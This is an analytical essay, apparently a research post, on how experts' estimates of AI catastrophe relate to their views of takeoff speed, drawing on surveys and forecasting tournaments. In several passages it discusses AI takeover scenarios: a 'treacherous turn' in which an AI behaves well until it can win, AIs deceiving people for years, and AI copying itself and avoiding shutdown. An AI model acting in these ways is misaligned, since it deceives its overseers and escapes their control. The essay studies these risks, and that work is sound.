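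His view of takeoff had also changed little. He expected progress to be smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it, but not necessarily over calendar time. An intelligence explosion would supply far more labour, so AI could improve very quickly without any jump from one system to the next.

Shah thought such an explosion would probably take years, and he distinguished between AI as a tool and AI as a researcher. Tools such as the microscope have always made scientists more productive, and growth has stayed steady. An AI that writes code very fast is still a tool. Growth accelerates when AI can come up with research ideas, because people can then use the gains from research to run more copies of the researcher. Shah expected the first AIs with this ability to be expensive, perhaps more expensive than humans, because they would explore many dead ends that a person would avoid.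 He thought it might take a decade to build even these first versions.

Shah proposed watching for an explosion by combining many benchmarks into a single score and checking whether it starts to rise faster. At the time of the interview, the graph he had made with the research group Epoch AI was still roughly a straight line.

He also suggested that alignment research might keep up even in a quick intelligence explosion, because it increasingly resembles ordinary AI research. An AI that speeds up AI research should therefore speed up alignment research too, provided developers devote computing power to it. He was less hopeful about governance, which needs different skills and involves people who may not want AI to do their work. Someone who accepts this argument should worry less about misalignment in a fast but smooth takeoff, and more about governments failing to keep up.

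### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Shah based his low estimate on a view of takeoff, while Garfinkel started with other people's arguments for a high one. In his London talk *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) asked whether people's original reasons for working on AI risk were still good. Most of the published case for an existential accident came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning.

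In the standard story, a single AI makes a massive jump in capability, its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a disastrous way they never intended. Garfinkel doubted each part of this. He saw no clear reason to expect such a jump, and referred his audience to Grace and Christiano. He also pointed out that developers today usually shape a system's behaviour with feedback while it gradually becomes more capable, rather than giving it a goal once it is already capable. Nobody can write down exactly what people want, but he suggested that AI might still learn it from examples, as it learns to recognise faces without anyone writing down exactly how.

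Only the first of these doubts is about takeoff. The others are reasons to think the risk is lower even if AI improves suddenly, so if Garfinkel's estimate fell, it could have fallen for at least three reasons.

He said his objections weren't decisive and that AI safety and governance still stood "head and shoulders above" most other areas people might work in, partly because fewer than a hundred people were working on them with the very long term in mind. He also discussed dangers that don't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities, such as the possibility that AI makes war between great powers more likely. But he warned against "justification drift", in which people stay just as interested in AI while their reasons keep changing. Ngo raised much the same worry in 2019.

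Garfinkel went through the classic arguments at greater length in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), recorded about a year before it was published. The interview lowered at least one listener's estimate of the chance of a takeoff in under six months, from 10–30% to 5–20%. That listener had put the chance at about 50% after reading *Superintelligence*.

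Garfinkel also said that if people had failed to notice the flaws in the classic arguments for years, they should worry about their ability to judge new ones. That applies to stories of gradual catastrophe such as Christiano's, which had received much less scrutiny than Bostrom's book.

### Garfinkel's estimate

Garfinkel gave no probability of catastrophe in the 2018 talk. In 2022 he apparently put his estimate in the low-to-mid single digits and warned that it was very volatile. But in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, published that year, he wrote that misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk.

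A figure that low limits how dangerous Garfinkel can have thought gradual takeoffs were. If his total was 4% and he considered a gradual takeoff 90% likely, he could have put the risk from a gradual one at no more than about 4.4%, even if he thought sudden takeoffs carried no risk. Shah's figures imply 5% or 11%, depending on whether longtermists act. The risk Shah allowed for discontinuous takeoffs would by itself account for Garfinkel's entire 4%.

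Garfinkel did connect takeoff to the size of the estimate. He criticised Yudkowsky's early 50% estimate partly because it rested on sudden takeoff, and by 2020 he had become more sceptical of the classic arguments himself. His low estimate is therefore what one would expect, but without an earlier number from him, nobody can say how far he moved. He had also given up on another premise besides sudden takeoff, as he agreed with Shah's objection to "coherence arguments", which try to show mathematically that a very capable AI must act as if it were maximising some goal.

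Doubting an argument for sudden takeoff is also not evidence that gradual takeoff is safe. A person who drops the argument still has to decide how dangerous gradual takeoff is, and the classic authors had written little about that question. The volatility of Garfinkel's estimate is understandable if it depended mainly on his answer.

### Bostrom's treatment of takeoff

Many of the arguments that Garfinkel questioned came from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wrote there that the speed of takeoff depends on two things, the amount of skilled effort going into improving an AI and how strongly the AI resists improvement, which he called "recalcitrance". In symbols,

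rate of improvement = effort ÷ recalcitrance

At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the AI. Beyond a point Bostrom called the crossover, the AI supplies most of it. If its contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance (the difficulty of further progress) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the AI gets smarter, growth is faster still. But if each improvement becomes much harder than the last, growth can stay slow. Yudkowsky's 2008 equation had the same feedback loop, but Bostrom made recalcitrance a separate quantity that people could argue about.

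Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. Speed mattered to his case because it affects whether one project can get far enough ahead to dominate the world. If takeoff lasts a few days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to go through it at the same time, so a lead of a few months could be decisive, whereas if it lasts decades, several projects will probably advance together. In a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", he combined the possibility of a decisive lead with the claims that a superintelligent AI could have almost any goal and would seek resources whatever that goal was.

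In the same chapter, Bostrom also warns of what he calls a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it can win. Christiano and Carlsmith describe the same danger. This danger doesn't require a fast takeoff, so someone who accepted everything in the book and then came to expect a slower takeoff should lower their estimate of catastrophe, but not to zero.

### Bostrom's estimate since 2014

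Bostrom gave no overall probability of catastrophe in *Superintelligence*. People have since attributed two figures to him from around that time: less than 50%, from a lecture about the book, and less than 20%, which has no clear original source. Both are upper bounds, and an estimate of 10% would fit either, so they can't show a trend. In 2002 he had written that it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%, but that covered everything from nuclear war to engineered diseases.

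In a 2024 interview with the science presenter Liv Boeree, Bostrom said that slow and medium-speed takeoffs had gained credibility compared with fast ones. According to one listener's summary, he didn't want to overstate this. Bostrom's medium-speed category is broad enough to include a six-month takeoff, which most people would call fast.

According to the same summary, he said his estimate of doom had gone up, at least when he included dangers besides AI. He seems to have been thinking of his argument elsewhere that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilisation. He had also come to expect advanced AI somewhat sooner, which could raise the risk from AI, while a slower takeoff lowers it. He didn't say how the two changes affected his estimate for AI alone, or connect the overall rise to takeoff.

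Bostrom's recent writing about how good the future could be, and his worry that people might never build advanced AI, don't imply that his estimate of catastrophe has fallen, as some readers had assumed. In a 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. If people now alive can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of doom is below about 97%. This counts only the interests of people who already exist, and Bostrom tries many different probabilities of doom without endorsing one. For many of them, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully. A gradual takeoff would make such a pause much easier, because developers would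 have time to recognise when to stop.

Even a complete record of Bostrom's estimates might show little effect from his change of mind about takeoff speed. Suppose that in 2014 he put the total risk at 20% and the chance of a fast or moderate takeoff at 70%. The risk given such a takeoff could then be at most about 29%, because 70% of 29% is about 20%. If he later moved 20 percentage points of probability to slow takeoffs, and thought those completely safe, his total would fall by less than 6 points.

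## Researchers who came to expect a fast takeoff or put numbers on one

Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner both came to expect a faster takeoff than they once had, Will MacAskill has turned to preparing for an intelligence explosion, and the blogger Scott Alexander has published an unusually detailed forecast of how long takeoff will last. None of the four has published a higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe that clearly resulted from expecting a faster takeoff, even though a faster takeoff should be more worrying if a slower one should be less so. Kokotajlo's estimate fell soon after he said he expected a faster takeoff.

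### Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In 2021 he reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 65%, although his probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to only about 44%. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he wrote that his real view was "somewhat more pessimistic" than the product, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

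The same year, Kokotajlo published a story about the near future. He later said it was heading for AI capable of taking over in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. In spring 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told The New York Times to expect a "very slow takeoff". Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, thought many of his colleagues were mistaken. He now expected a faster takeoff than in his story, probably starting a little sooner, and put his p(doom) at about 80%.

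Not long afterwards Kokotajlo was giving 70%. When a commenter who remembered him saying 85% asked why it had dropped, he didn't dispute the earlier figure and gave several reasons for the change. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had said publicly that they were worried. The public and people in power had responded to the warnings better than he expected, and OpenAI was saying that superintelligence might kill everyone and needed regulation. Researchers had also made some progress in understanding what happens inside AI models. He therefore thought companies were less likely to keep governments convinced that there was no danger until it was too late.

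None of these reasons concerns takeoff speed. Another commenter became more pessimistic after watching the same events. AI had not stalled below human level, and governments and companies were not handling the risk especially well, so the commenter thought the best futures had also become less likely.

A change in timelines alone could explain the earlier rise in Kokotajlo's estimate, from 65% in 2021 to the remembered 85%. The 65% allowed for a 23% chance that nobody would be able to build such AI by 2070. Dividing 65% by the remaining 77% gives 84%, so he could have reached about 85% just by becoming sure that such AI was coming by then, without expecting a faster takeoff.

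His stated hopes help explain why a faster takeoff might not have mattered much to him. About two-thirds of his hope rested on people agreeing not to build the most dangerous AI for several years. Most of the rest depended on finding a simple goal that would be safe to give an AI, such as honesty. He said he would be much more optimistic if he thought timelines were longer. Such an agreement has to come before takeoff, so it depends more on how long people have until takeoff than on how fast takeoff is. He also wasn't reassured by the thought that superintelligent AIs might need as long as five years to make people economically and militarily obsolete.

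### AI 2027 and the later forecasts

Kokotajlo, who already had some reputation as a forecaster, published AI 2027 in April 2025 with Alexander, Eli Lifland and others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander credited him with getting nearly everything right in his 2021 story, apart from details such as when the United States restricted chip exports to China.

In AI 2027, a fictional company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows within the year. The scenario has one ending in which AI kills everyone and another in which it doesn't, depending on what people decide. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) gave a median of about one year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence, with wide error margins, assuming that the coder arrived in March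 2027 and that the computing power used for training didn't grow.

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasts with a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). With Lifland's assumptions, the model gave longer timelines and a slower median takeoff. The takeoff was slower mainly because AI's improvements feed on each other less strongly in the new model. In the AI 2027 version, each doubling of the speed of AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if AI improved only at choosing experiments and learning from them.

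If the first doubling took four months, the first ten would take about 13 months at a ratio of 0.7 but nearly nine years at 1.2. The two forecasts differ by much less than that because the new one also includes the effects of better coding and a growing supply of chips. The new forecast still gave a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

After adjusting for what the model left out, Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60% chance within three. Kokotajlo said his views on takeoff were similar, apart from differences in their assumptions. He trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines and, like Lifland, moved some probability from the slow end of its range to the fast end.

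Since then his timelines have shortened, while his group has come to expect a somewhat slower takeoff. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his colleagues reported slightly shorter timelines again. They forecast a slower takeoff because they had previously overlooked the time developers need to retrain their AI whenever they find a better method, and including it made the fastest takeoffs less likely. They also estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the pace in AI 2027.

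| Date | Kokotajlo's timelines | Takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Advanced AI by 2030 (median) | Roughly a year in his story | 65% by 2070 |
| Spring 2023 | Probably a bit shorter | Faster than in the story | About 80%, then 70% |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027, in the scenario | About a year (median) | None in the forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coding in late 2029 | Slower median in the new model | None in the forecast |
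| April 2026 | Automated coding in mid 2028 | No change reported | None in the forecast |
| Summer 2026 | Slightly shorter | Somewhat slower after a correction | None in the forecast |

Newspapers have sometimes treated the changes in timelines as news about catastrophe. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" about the December model. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and other articles contained substantial errors.

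Readers can't infer Kokotajlo's current p(doom) from these forecasts. In summer 2026 the group decided to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. In 2023 he had placed most of his hope in people agreeing to slow it down, so he could become much more or less worried as the politics changed without changing his view of takeoff.

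### Leopold Aschenbrenner and "foom"

Aschenbrenner connected risk to takeoff speed more explicitly than Kokotajlo did. In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), he told Carlsmith that doom depended on "quite specific premises". Either AI would have to go through a "foom", or many AI systems would have to deceive people for years in a correlated way. He put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 0.5%, or 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines.

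Aschenbrenner expected people to be able to stop a dangerous AI if there was no sudden takeoff, or "foom", because other powerful systems would already exist. He compared such an AI to China, which he described as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge army. He argued that other countries keep China in check, and he expected competition to restrain AI in the same way. People could tell one AI to fight another, and a navy could stop shipments of chips to an AI that was trying to take over. But he wrote that "we are doomed" if somebody in a garage could suddenly build very advanced AI in a world that otherwise looked like 2021.

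He found long-term deception somewhat implausible because an AI would have to behave well throughout testing and for years afterwards, while countries that distrusted each other all put it, or very similar systems, in charge of their armies. He also thought that if people did let AI take over, it would probably be only slightly misaligned, and might, for example, pursue economic growth but neglect opera.

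Carlsmith replied that competition between AIs might not help people, just as competition between humans doesn't help chimpanzees. AI systems could all be misaligned at the same time without plotting together, because nobody had worked out how to align them. He also pointed out that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a dangerous one might need only a small share of the world's chips to run. But he agreed that in slower takeoffs people could probably bargain with AIs that were not yet very powerful, and he found some comfort in that.

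Aschenbrenner gave a 25% chance that people would be able to build such AI by 2070, so his estimate of the risk if they could was about 2%. If he meant literally that everyone would be doomed after a foom, he can't have thought a foom was more than about 2% likely.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays forecasting an intelligence explosion. He thought AI might be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and that hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of progress in AI methods in a year or less. He thought aligning superintelligence was solvable, but that things could easily go wrong while AI was improving so quickly. He doesn't seem to have published a new probability of catastrophe to replace his earlier estimate of 0.5%.

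His timelines and his view of takeoff had both changed. Becoming certain that people could build such AI would have raised his estimate only to about 2%. If he had also come to think a foom 50% likely, and still thought a foom meant certain doom, his estimate would have risen above 50%.

He probably didn't believe that in 2024, because the explosion he forecast is unlike the one in the garage. It would happen in a few enormous data centres, which governments could find and shut down, and in 2021 he had relied on governments being able to do this. But he had also relied on rival AIs of similar strength, and that protection is weaker if one company can gain several years of progress on its competitors in a few months. By his earlier reasoning, his estimate should have risen, but how much depends on how far he trusted each defence.

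### Will MacAskill

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at about 3%. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI might produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. He hadn't published a probability for such an explosion in 2022, so it's hard to say how far his expectations had moved.

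Later in 2025 MacAskill criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Rob Bensinger took him to be fairly relaxed about AI. MacAskill answered that he expected "massive acceleration", which he considered the key challenge, and that the risk of AI takeover was "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)". That range described a position he thought he shared with several other researchers, including Christiano. He said he was more optimistic than they were and gave his own range as 1–10%, depending on exactly what the question meant. His 2022 estimate of 3% falls within that range, so there is no visible rise.

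He expected a milder explosion than some other researchers did. His best guess was that the first year after AI fully automated AI research would bring three to five years' worth of progress at current rates. He gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger explosion. If he put that chance at 15% and the total risk of takeover at 3%, the risk of takeover in a much larger explosion could be at most 20%, even with no risk otherwise. If he put the total risk at 10%, it could be as high as 67%. His range for the total risk is too wide to show how much of his worry depends on speed.

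A fast takeoff can also worry him because of risks that an estimate of AI takeover doesn't cover. He expects people to make serious mistakes about the future even if they solve alignment, and he is concerned that a small group might use AI to seize power. Someone who comes to expect less time for decisions about these risks could become much more worried without changing their probability of AI takeover.

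MacAskill also thought that shorter timelines might make takeoff slower, because if AI starts improving itself while computing power is still scarce, the shortage will hold it back and society will have longer to react. He went back and forth on whether speeding up AI development would be good, but in 2025 he leaned slightly towards thinking so. In the AI Futures Project's model, by contrast, takeoff tends to be faster when AI arrives sooner, because some of the assumptions that make AI arrive sooner also make it improve faster afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the model was right about this. Part of him thought that a late takeoff would be extremely fast, since so many chips would have piled up by then.

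### Scott Alexander

Alexander helped write AI 2027 but never thought its timetable likely. When it came out, he gave only about a 20% chance of things going that fast. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He then estimated how long several later developments would take, counting from AGI's arrival.

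| Time from AGI until... | 25% chance it is less than | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No useful figure |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

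Alexander gives a fast takeoff a 25% chance if takeoff ends when AI surpasses the top human geniuses. If it ends when AI can advance technology by a century in a year, he puts the chance that it lasts less than a year below 25%. His median takeoff is slow by either measure. But he also expects AI to surpass human geniuses before ordinary companies have finished adopting AI that matches their staff, which is closer to what people who expect a fast takeoff have usually predicted.

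His main estimate of the risk was a 20% chance that the first AIs people could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. If that didn't happen, he gave a 30% chance that something else would permanently limit humanity's potential, such as a dictatorship or a war on the way to superintelligence. The combined risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%, but he uses "p(doom)" for the 20%.

In 2023 he had put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about a third, so his estimate seems to have fallen. He had no comparable takeoff forecast from that time, and in 2026 he didn't attribute the lower number to a change in his view of takeoff speed. He mentioned that language models seemed surprisingly friendly and that AI might be able to solve the alignment problem before it could take over.

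He also roughly estimated that a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. Some of that difference comes from the quality of the team, so extra time alone should lower p(doom) by less. Even if p(doom) were 20 points higher in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, doubling his probability of a fast takeoff from 25% to 50% would raise his overall estimate by only 5 points.

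A change that small might never appear in his published figure. He had settled on 20% before he considered an international pause in AI development realistic. By 2026 he thought there was a 40% chance that the United States and China would agree to a well-designed one in time. If a pause removed all the danger, that chance would reduce his estimate to 12%. He kept it at 20% because he thought a pause was more likely in futures that were already going well and would mostly delay the danger. He guessed that the true figure was a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below once he allowed for a possible one, and he rounded both to 20%. He admitted that he might be too attached to a number that sounded neither too high nor too low.

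## What surveys and forecasting studies show

Surveys include some of the many researchers who don't publish essays about AI risk and who may think differently from those who do. In a 2020 survey, most respondents said they had come to think a sudden takeover by a single AI was less likely, but they may not have become less worried about AI overall. Finding out would require asking the same people about both takeoff and total risk at least twice, and the best-known studies didn't do that.

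### The sudden-takeover scenario in 2020

In August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. They got 75 replies. In one scenario, named after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Two others came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The last two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war that AI makes worse.

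The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Half of the respondents gave the *Superintelligence* scenario between 5% and 20%. When Clarke and his colleagues added up each respondent's answers for that scenario and Christiano's two, the median total was 50%. These researchers still worried a lot about misaligned AI, but most no longer thought a catastrophe would probably come from one AI suddenly seizing control.

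In the same survey, 69% said they had lowered their probability for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues warned that respondents may have done so only because they had come to expect some other catastrophe to happen first, not because they found a fast takeoff less plausible. The scenario also combines several claims, so someone who still expected a fast takeoff but now expected several AIs to go through it together would have lowered their estimate too. Respondents were relying on memory, sometimes of what they had believed many years before.

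Even if most respondents had moved away from fast takeoff, their total estimates might not have fallen, because they might also have come to think the other scenarios more dangerous. The same respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time, but there are no earlier totals from them for comparison.

### Bensinger's claim and his survey

In September 2017 Rob Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university groups would see more than a 10% chance that researchers fail to solve some technical safety problem and the future permanently loses a large part of its value. He repeated the claim in 2021 while arguing that people who write about AI risk tend to publish low numbers. Shah offered to bet against it, and doubted that it had been true in 2017 either. Carlsmith said it didn't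 fit well with what he knew of researchers' views outside MIRI.

In May 2021 Bensinger sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first cause and 30% for the second.

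His own colleagues were much more worried than the rest. Five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and their median answer to the second question was 70%. The median among the 22 who named another employer was 26%. But five people can't move an average of 44 very far, and without them the mean would fall only from about 40% to 35%. (Another 17 named no employer, so a few more of MIRI's staff may be among them.)

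Bensinger's 80% turned out to be too high. Of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who named one of his five organisations, 11 (58%) put the first probability above 10%. Among the technical researchers it was 10 out of 15. None of them named DeepMind. Bensinger said the result cast some doubt on his original claim, though he thought researchers' views had also shifted since 2017. The survey can't show whether they had, because nobody asked them the question in 2017. The result also depends on setting the threshold at above 10%, since at least eight of the 44 respondents answered exactly 10%.

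Bensinger's survey found a median estimate of 30% for catastrophe from misaligned AI, three times the 10% that Clarke and his colleagues had found nine months earlier for AI catastrophes of all kinds. The earlier question covered more kinds of catastrophe, so it should have produced the higher number. The difference probably comes from who answered and how the questions were asked. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the earlier survey worked at MIRI. That survey also made people choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The two medians therefore probably don't show that researchers became far more worried between the surveys.

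AI researchers in general give lower estimates than specialists in AI risk. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a survey from 2012–2014 found estimates of around 20% among philosophers of AI and people in other speculative fields, and around 7% among ordinary technical researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the medians on the extinction questions were 5%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey's wording and of its funding by people close to effective altruism, a movement that already treated AI as a threat to humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses a separate concern, that unconcerned researchers might have quit partway through. So few people dropped out that the medians would still be 5% if all of them had been the least concerned. The low dropout rate doesn't resolve the criticism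 of the wording, and the gap between Bensinger's survey and the earlier one suggests that wording can matter a great deal.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters for their probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. The forecasters first worked alone, then argued with each other on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. The table shows the medians from *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* next to Carlsmith's original figures.

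| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Superforecasters' running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of his argument. Their medians imply a 42% chance that people will be able to build such AI, will have strong reasons to, and will find safe versions much harder to build than dangerous ones. His credences imply 21%. They were far more optimistic about the second half, and differed most from him on whether AI that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. If they had shared his credences for the last two premises, their medians would multiply to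 about 4%, close to his 5%.

Carlsmith had thought disempowerment was less likely in a slow takeoff, so the superforecasters may have expected a slower takeoff than he did. They may also have trusted governments more, or thought it would be very hard for any AI to overpower eight billion people. The questionnaire covered when advanced AI would arrive but not how long takeoff would last, so their answers can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

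Carlsmith moved slightly towards the forecasters' estimates. He reasoned that he would have become more worried if their numbers had been higher than his, so to be consistent he should become a little less worried when they were lower. He was least willing to defer on the last premise, since whether it would be a catastrophe for humanity to lose power to AI is largely an ethical question. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, but he suspected that good forecasters' main advantage may lie in how much weight they give to familiar considerations, a skill that might not show up in their writing.

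The superforecasters' longer-range forecasts were less reassuring. If AGI arrived by 2070, they estimated a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

Twelve other people had reviewed the report for Carlsmith, and their estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. In his summary of their main objections, he mentions takeoff for only two of them, Aschenbrenner, who estimated 0.5%, and Soares, who gave the highest estimate. The others mostly raised different points, such as longer timelines or doubts that an AI would seek power.

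### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither changed the other's estimates much.

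Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged deeply enough, so the institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. It recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The participants read background material, argued online and held regular one-to-one calls with someone from the other side. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

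The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Small changes are normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. Asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

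Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five of the six explained why, and none of them mentioned takeoff speed. Three said that after the release of GPT-4, politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. Kokotajlo gave much the same reason for lowering his estimate that year. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. The study counted only extinction or a near-total collapse lasting a million years as existential catastrophe, so this person could lower their forecast while still expecting people to lose control.

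### What would have changed their minds

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. The one that mattered most to the concerned group was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would say their own probability of catastrophe had halved. If so, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, but the sceptics wouldn't change theirs. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reached 5%, the median sceptic would go up to 1%.

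It might be hard to tell whether those five researchers' estimates had halved, because Christiano's answers vary a lot from day to day and Ngo has published little to compare with.

One of the best questions for reducing the disagreement between the two sides was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer in 2030 would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

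A few of the questions were closely related to takeoff speed, including two about developments that could drive an intelligence explosion, labelled "AI writes AI" and "Fast AI efficiency gains". The median concerned participant gave the first a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if it happened and about 21% if it didn't. By the formula for changes in takeoff speed, someone with those estimates who raised the 10% to 50% would raise their total risk estimate by less than 4 percentage points. The difference between the two risk estimates was about the same for the second question. These figures are only a rough guide, because they come from ten-minute forecasts and the institute calculated the "if it didn't" figures from participants' other answers. The questions also cover how soon something happens, not just how fast AI improves afterwards.

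The most informative question for the concerned group, which had a later deadline, was whether economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. Growth at that rate would double output in about five years if it continued. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. But participants disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. One concerned participant said it would lower their estimate to about 25%, because advanced AI would have existed for a year without killing everyone. A sceptic thought it might mean that AI had become influential before people had developed adequate controls. Evidence of a gradual takeoff could therefore move two people's estimates in opposite directions, which an average would not show.

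The clearest difference over speed appeared in the answers to two other questions. Both groups were about 90% confident that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics apparently expected AI to match or beat people at almost everything for centuries before replacing them in that role, which is an extremely slow takeoff, at least in terms of power. They also thought catastrophe by 2100 was very unlikely.

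This is consistent with people who foresee a slower takeoff being less worried. But the institute had chosen the two groups because they disagreed about the risk, and they also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how far to trust theoretical arguments. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap is due to speed. Some of the gap also reflects disagreement about timing. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, the two groups' medians were 40% and 30%.

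Superforecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the specialists expected 2030. AI models reached that standard in 2025. According to You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to AI benchmark results that had since happened. This is a good reason to distrust their timelines, but a weaker reason to distrust their estimates of the danger. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises already thought it 80% likely that people could build the relevant kind of AI by 2070. Raising that probability to 100% would increase their overall estimate only from 1% to 1.25%.

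### Speed and risk in the same people

| Study | Respondents | What it asked about speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | 75 researchers | Whether they had lowered the sudden-takeover scenario | Asked once |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 researchers | Nothing | Asked once |
| Carlsmith's premises, 2023 | Superforecasters | Nothing | Before and after discussion |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | 22 forecasters and specialists | Growth, AI that writes AI, when AI replaces humans as the main force | Before and after eight weeks |

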